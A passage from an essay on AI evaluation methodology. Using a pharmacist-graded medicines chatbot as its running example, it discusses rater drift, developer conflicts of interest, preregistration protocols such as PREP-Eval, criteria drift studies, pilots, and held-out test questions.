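People's choices between two answers were steadier. In 2024, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend. Most of the drift in the "both are bad" votes disappeared when the researchers corrected for it using votes on other unchanged models. The medicines team could do something similar by mixing 20 old answers, unlabelled, into each new batch the pharmacists mark. If the old answers get lower marks than before, the pharmacists have become stricter. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) applies a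 similar correction, subtracting the change in each participant's ratings of control ideas from their later ratings of AI-generated ones.

The same study is a reason to interpret product feedback carefully, since people may complain that a product has got worse when it hasn't changed. Still, a product team has complaints to work from, while an evaluation team may not get any.

### Dissent and independence

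When product designers disagree, they can often build both versions and compare them. If half the team wants a form and half wants a question, the company can show each version to some of its users. An evaluation team can also measure two constructs, but the manager still has to make one decision about the release.

The timing of an objection matters more in evaluation than in ordinary design work. If a pharmacist objects to a criterion of 86% before the test, her colleagues have to consider her reasons. Once the chatbot has scored 88%, they may suspect that she just wants it to fail, and she may suspect an engineer who defends 86% of just wanting it to pass. The guide's advice to record disagreements suits both kinds of workshop, but an evaluation team should do it before anyone knows the score.

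Design studios benefit from involving builders because they know what they can build. An AI system's developers are also useful to evaluators because they know where the system is weak, but they have a stake in the result. *PREP-Eval*, a protocol by Carro, Burnell and colleagues for planning and reporting AI evaluations, lists ways developers could make their own systems look better: reporting only the benchmarks on which a system does well, testing it on its training data, or choosing favourable comparisons and metrics. The protocol compares this to medicine, where drug developers' incentives led people to hide evidence of side effects.

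All eight engineers on the medicines team helped build the chatbot. They could still suggest tests, as long as someone else kept the final questions and an outside pharmacist marked the answers without knowing which version of the chatbot wrote them.

### Co-design and requirements work

In co-design, users and other affected people help to design a system instead of only reacting to it. In *Making AI Evaluation Deployment Relevant Through Context Specification*, Holmes and colleagues write that co-design and other participatory methods produce constructs that reflect local values and harms, but mainly for designing systems rather than evaluating them. They cite four works for this but don't count how many projects served each purpose. One of the four reviews both the design and the evaluation of explainable AI.

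There are counterexamples. The seven colleagues used a standard design technique when they chose metrics for invented users in a 60-minute workshop. Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2024), in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, had both experts and ordinary users write criteria for a language model's answers.

*Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026), an ethnographic study, describes a team that involved teaching experts in setting the criteria for a chatbot. The experts later rated its responses, and the team compared their ratings with a language model's. The technical lead also described trying out criteria to see which ones separated the models. This is sensible for choosing between models but risky for deciding whether any of them is good enough. If every model fails to ask about warfarin, for example, a criterion that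 checks for this won't separate them, and a team that keeps only the criteria that do will drop it.

A few cases can't refute a claim about what most projects do, so Holmes and colleagues may be right. But the cases show that a team can choose to use the methods for evaluation.

Requirements work, in which programmers and customers agree on what software must do, is closer to evaluation than co-design is. A requirement such as "The chatbot must ask about other medicines before it gives a dose" is already most of a test. However, Carro and colleagues point out that developers often don't understand an AI system's capabilities well enough to specify them, and that many of its tasks have no single right answer. The medicines team can check every requirement on its list and still miss behaviour that nobody thought to prohibit, such as suggesting that a patient try her husband's tablets.

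### Fixing the plan in advance

PREP-Eval has six phases: goals, evaluation design, project plan, data collection, data analysis and conclusions. At the end of the third phase, the team preregisters the evaluation by depositing its plan in a repository that records the date. The plan covers the purpose, methods and intended analysis, with a justification for each choice. The team can make it public or show it only to selected reviewers. After the evaluation, the team writes a report that explains any departures from the plan.

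Carro and colleagues answer two common objections to preregistration. The first is that it takes too much work. They reply that early planning can reveal problems, such as too little data for the intended analysis, before the team has paid for data collection. The second is that it prevents exploration. They reply that a team may still explore and change its plan, as long as it explains what it changed.

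They accept that the protocol is a poor fit for rushed evaluations, purely exploratory work and routine tests with settled methods. It also applies less directly when the main question is how AI affects people, so the medicines team's trial with volunteers would need methods from medicine or psychology as well. They illustrate the protocol with five existing studies and one invented case, but these examples can't show whether following it leads to better evaluations.

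Written criteria are easy to loosen. After a disappointing result, a marker who was looking for "explains the risk of bleeding" could decide that "mentions side effects" is close enough. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) therefore locked its full specification before any data was collected, in a system that records every edit. Its rules keep the original file unchanged even if a real flaw is found later.

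Ghosh and colleagues ask for an even earlier commitment in their reporting checklist, which includes a question about whether an evaluation's developers publicly registered its design before they finished building it.

Carro and colleagues go too far when they write that preregistration lets outsiders "be sure" that nobody used questionable practices to make a model look better. A company can register an easy test, or run the test privately before registering it. Outsiders who see the plan early can object to an easy test, but they may never find out about a private run.

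### Criteria that change during grading

In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) questioned whether people can settle their criteria in advance. They had built EvalGen, a tool that uses a language model to suggest criteria and write automatic checks for them. The user marks some outputs as good or bad, and EvalGen keeps the checks that best match those marks.

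Nine industry practitioners who had built products with language models tried EvalGen for up to 40 minutes each, thinking aloud. Their task was to check the work of GPT-3.5-Turbo, which had picked out and described up to three well-known names from each of 100 tweets. Five of the nine wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them had required every extracted name to be a proper noun, but after reading more outputs they wanted to require this of only most names. One participant said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." Shankar and colleagues call these changes criteria drift.

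They conclude that nobody can fully determine criteria before judging outputs, and suspect that more time wouldn't change this. That is a lot to infer from nine people doing a task in which none of them had a stake. Most participants also began by asking the tool for criteria, so they may have had few firm views of their own. A pharmacist who has treated patients on warfarin for years would probably start with clearer views.

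Teams should also treat the two kinds of drift differently. A pharmacist who reads 20 conversations and notices that the chatbot gives a dose before asking about other medicines has discovered a failure that the team should measure. But if an engineer sees that the chatbot asks about them in 80% of conversations and decides that 80% is enough, he has set the standard to match the result. The change from "every" to "most" in the tweet task looks more like the second kind, although the participants may have had good reasons for it.

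Participants who seemed to share a criterion could also interpret it differently. All nine wanted no hashtags in the output. One wanted the model to ignore a name like Nike if it appeared only as "#Nike", while another wanted the model to list Nike without the symbol. Both got the same automatic check, which matched only the second person's grades. In a team, evaluators using the same method already notice different problems, and members who revise their criteria separately could easily come to disagree even more.

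### A second study of drift

Szymanski and colleagues designed their study partly to investigate criteria drift. They recruited five dietitians, five maths teachers, and ten lay users who had received help with their diet or their studies. For each of three scenarios, participants spent about 10 minutes writing criteria from the prompt alone. They then read three models' answers and spent about 15 minutes refining their criteria or adding new ones.

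The second stage produced about as many criteria as the first, but on somewhat different subjects. Before seeing any answers, the dietitians wrote an average of 2.6 criteria each about asking the user follow-up questions, and none about whether the answer was easy to understand. Afterwards, they averaged 0.6 about follow-up questions and 4.2 about ease of understanding. The answers seem to have drawn their attention to wording, though they didn't necessarily abandon their earlier criteria. This matters for the medicines team because it's easier to criticise a sentence in an answer than to notice a question that the chatbot never asked.

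Reading the answers also had benefits. One dietitian added a rule against recommending the paleo diet after a model had suggested it.

Szymanski and colleagues say that their results confirm criteria drift, but they also ask whether participants were overfitting, meaning that they adapted their criteria too closely to the particular answers in front of them. The study can't settle this because the researchers had asked participants to refine or add criteria, so some change was almost guaranteed, and no comparison group spent another 15 minutes thinking without seeing any answers. Large revisions aren't inevitable, since the teaching experts in the ethnographic study made no major structural changes to their criteria after using the chatbot.

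Szymanski and colleagues recommend that experts write criteria before they see any outputs and, if the budget allows, review outputs afterwards. They compare this to teachers who write a marking scheme before reading students' work. Shankar and colleagues also use teaching as a comparison, but point out that instructors often update their marking schemes as they discover common errors. Teachers who write a scheme first and update it later usually mark the early papers again.

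### Pilot first, then fix

A team can let its criteria change during a pilot and finalize them before the main test. The medicines team could read 40 pilot conversations, let everyone add or reword criteria, agree on a final version and register it. It would then apply that version to 200 new conversations and leave the first 40 out of the result. PREP-Eval puts pilots just after registration, though it allows teams to return to earlier phases. For an unfamiliar construct, a pilot before registration seems better.

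*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) describes a strict version of this compromise. (P-hacking means trying different analyses until one gives the desired result.) The researchers tested 14 existing models in 11 configurations on two tasks. On 25 March 2026 they registered the final protocol, including rules for which future models would count, and then applied it to six models released later. Nobody could have seen the results in advance because the models didn't exist yet. The medicines team can't wait for a new chatbot, but it could use conversations that nobody on the team has read for much the same purpose.

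Registering a plan doesn't guarantee that a team will follow it. *IatroBench* (2026), a preregistered benchmark of what language models leave out of clinical answers, includes a table that compares the plan with what the researchers did. They had planned to exclude pilot data, but 540 of the 785 scores in one part of the analysis came from a pilot. They skipped a planned check of agreement with physicians. They also scored GPT-5.2's empty outputs, which they had planned to exclude. Under the registered rule, the first hypothesis held for five of the six models but not for GPT-5.2. Readers can judge how much these departures matter only because the plan and the table are available.

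If the medicines team wants to change a criterion after the main test, it can report the result under both the old and new versions. The plan limits what the team can claim, but it shouldn't be the only basis for deciding whether to release the chatbot. If the pharmacists find a new and dangerous kind of answer among the 200 conversations, the company should fix the chatbot even if it passed the test.

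### Is the difference only one of degree?

A product workshop facilitator might say that this contrast is exaggerated, because the design studio already has people work alone before they talk. The digital.gov guide also describes dot voting, in which people spend five minutes writing down features or user needs and then put three to five stickers on the ones they consider most important. It suggests private votes if the group is new or has little trust. This 15-minute exercise is close to a nominal group. The guide also warns that votes may favour the current design because it is familiar. An evaluation team might favour a familiar benchmark for the same reason.

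Product teams can also write evaluations as specifications. Shankar and colleagues compare their automatic checks to unit tests, the small pass-or-fail tests that programmers write for parts of a program. Two of their nine participants asked to export the checks as unit tests. Some wanted to run the checks in the live product to catch bad outputs before users saw them, which would make the evaluation part of the product.

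A team that knows how to run a good design workshop has little new to learn about running an evaluation session. But a problem arises when the same test serves as both the specification for a chatbot and the evidence that the chatbot meets it. Engineers are supposed to improve the chatbot until it meets the specification, but once they have worked through the test questions one by one, a high score is little evidence of how it handles other questions.

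Carro and colleagues suggest deciding at the start which tests will track progress during development and which the team will save for the finished system. The pharmacists could write 300 questions, give the engineers 200 and leave 100 with someone outside the project. If the finished chatbot asks about other medicines in 97% of the engineers' 200 questions but only 80% of the 100 held back, it has probably learned the questions it was developed on rather than a general habit of asking. The engineers can then work on the other 100 too, but the pharmacists will have to write new ones for the next test.
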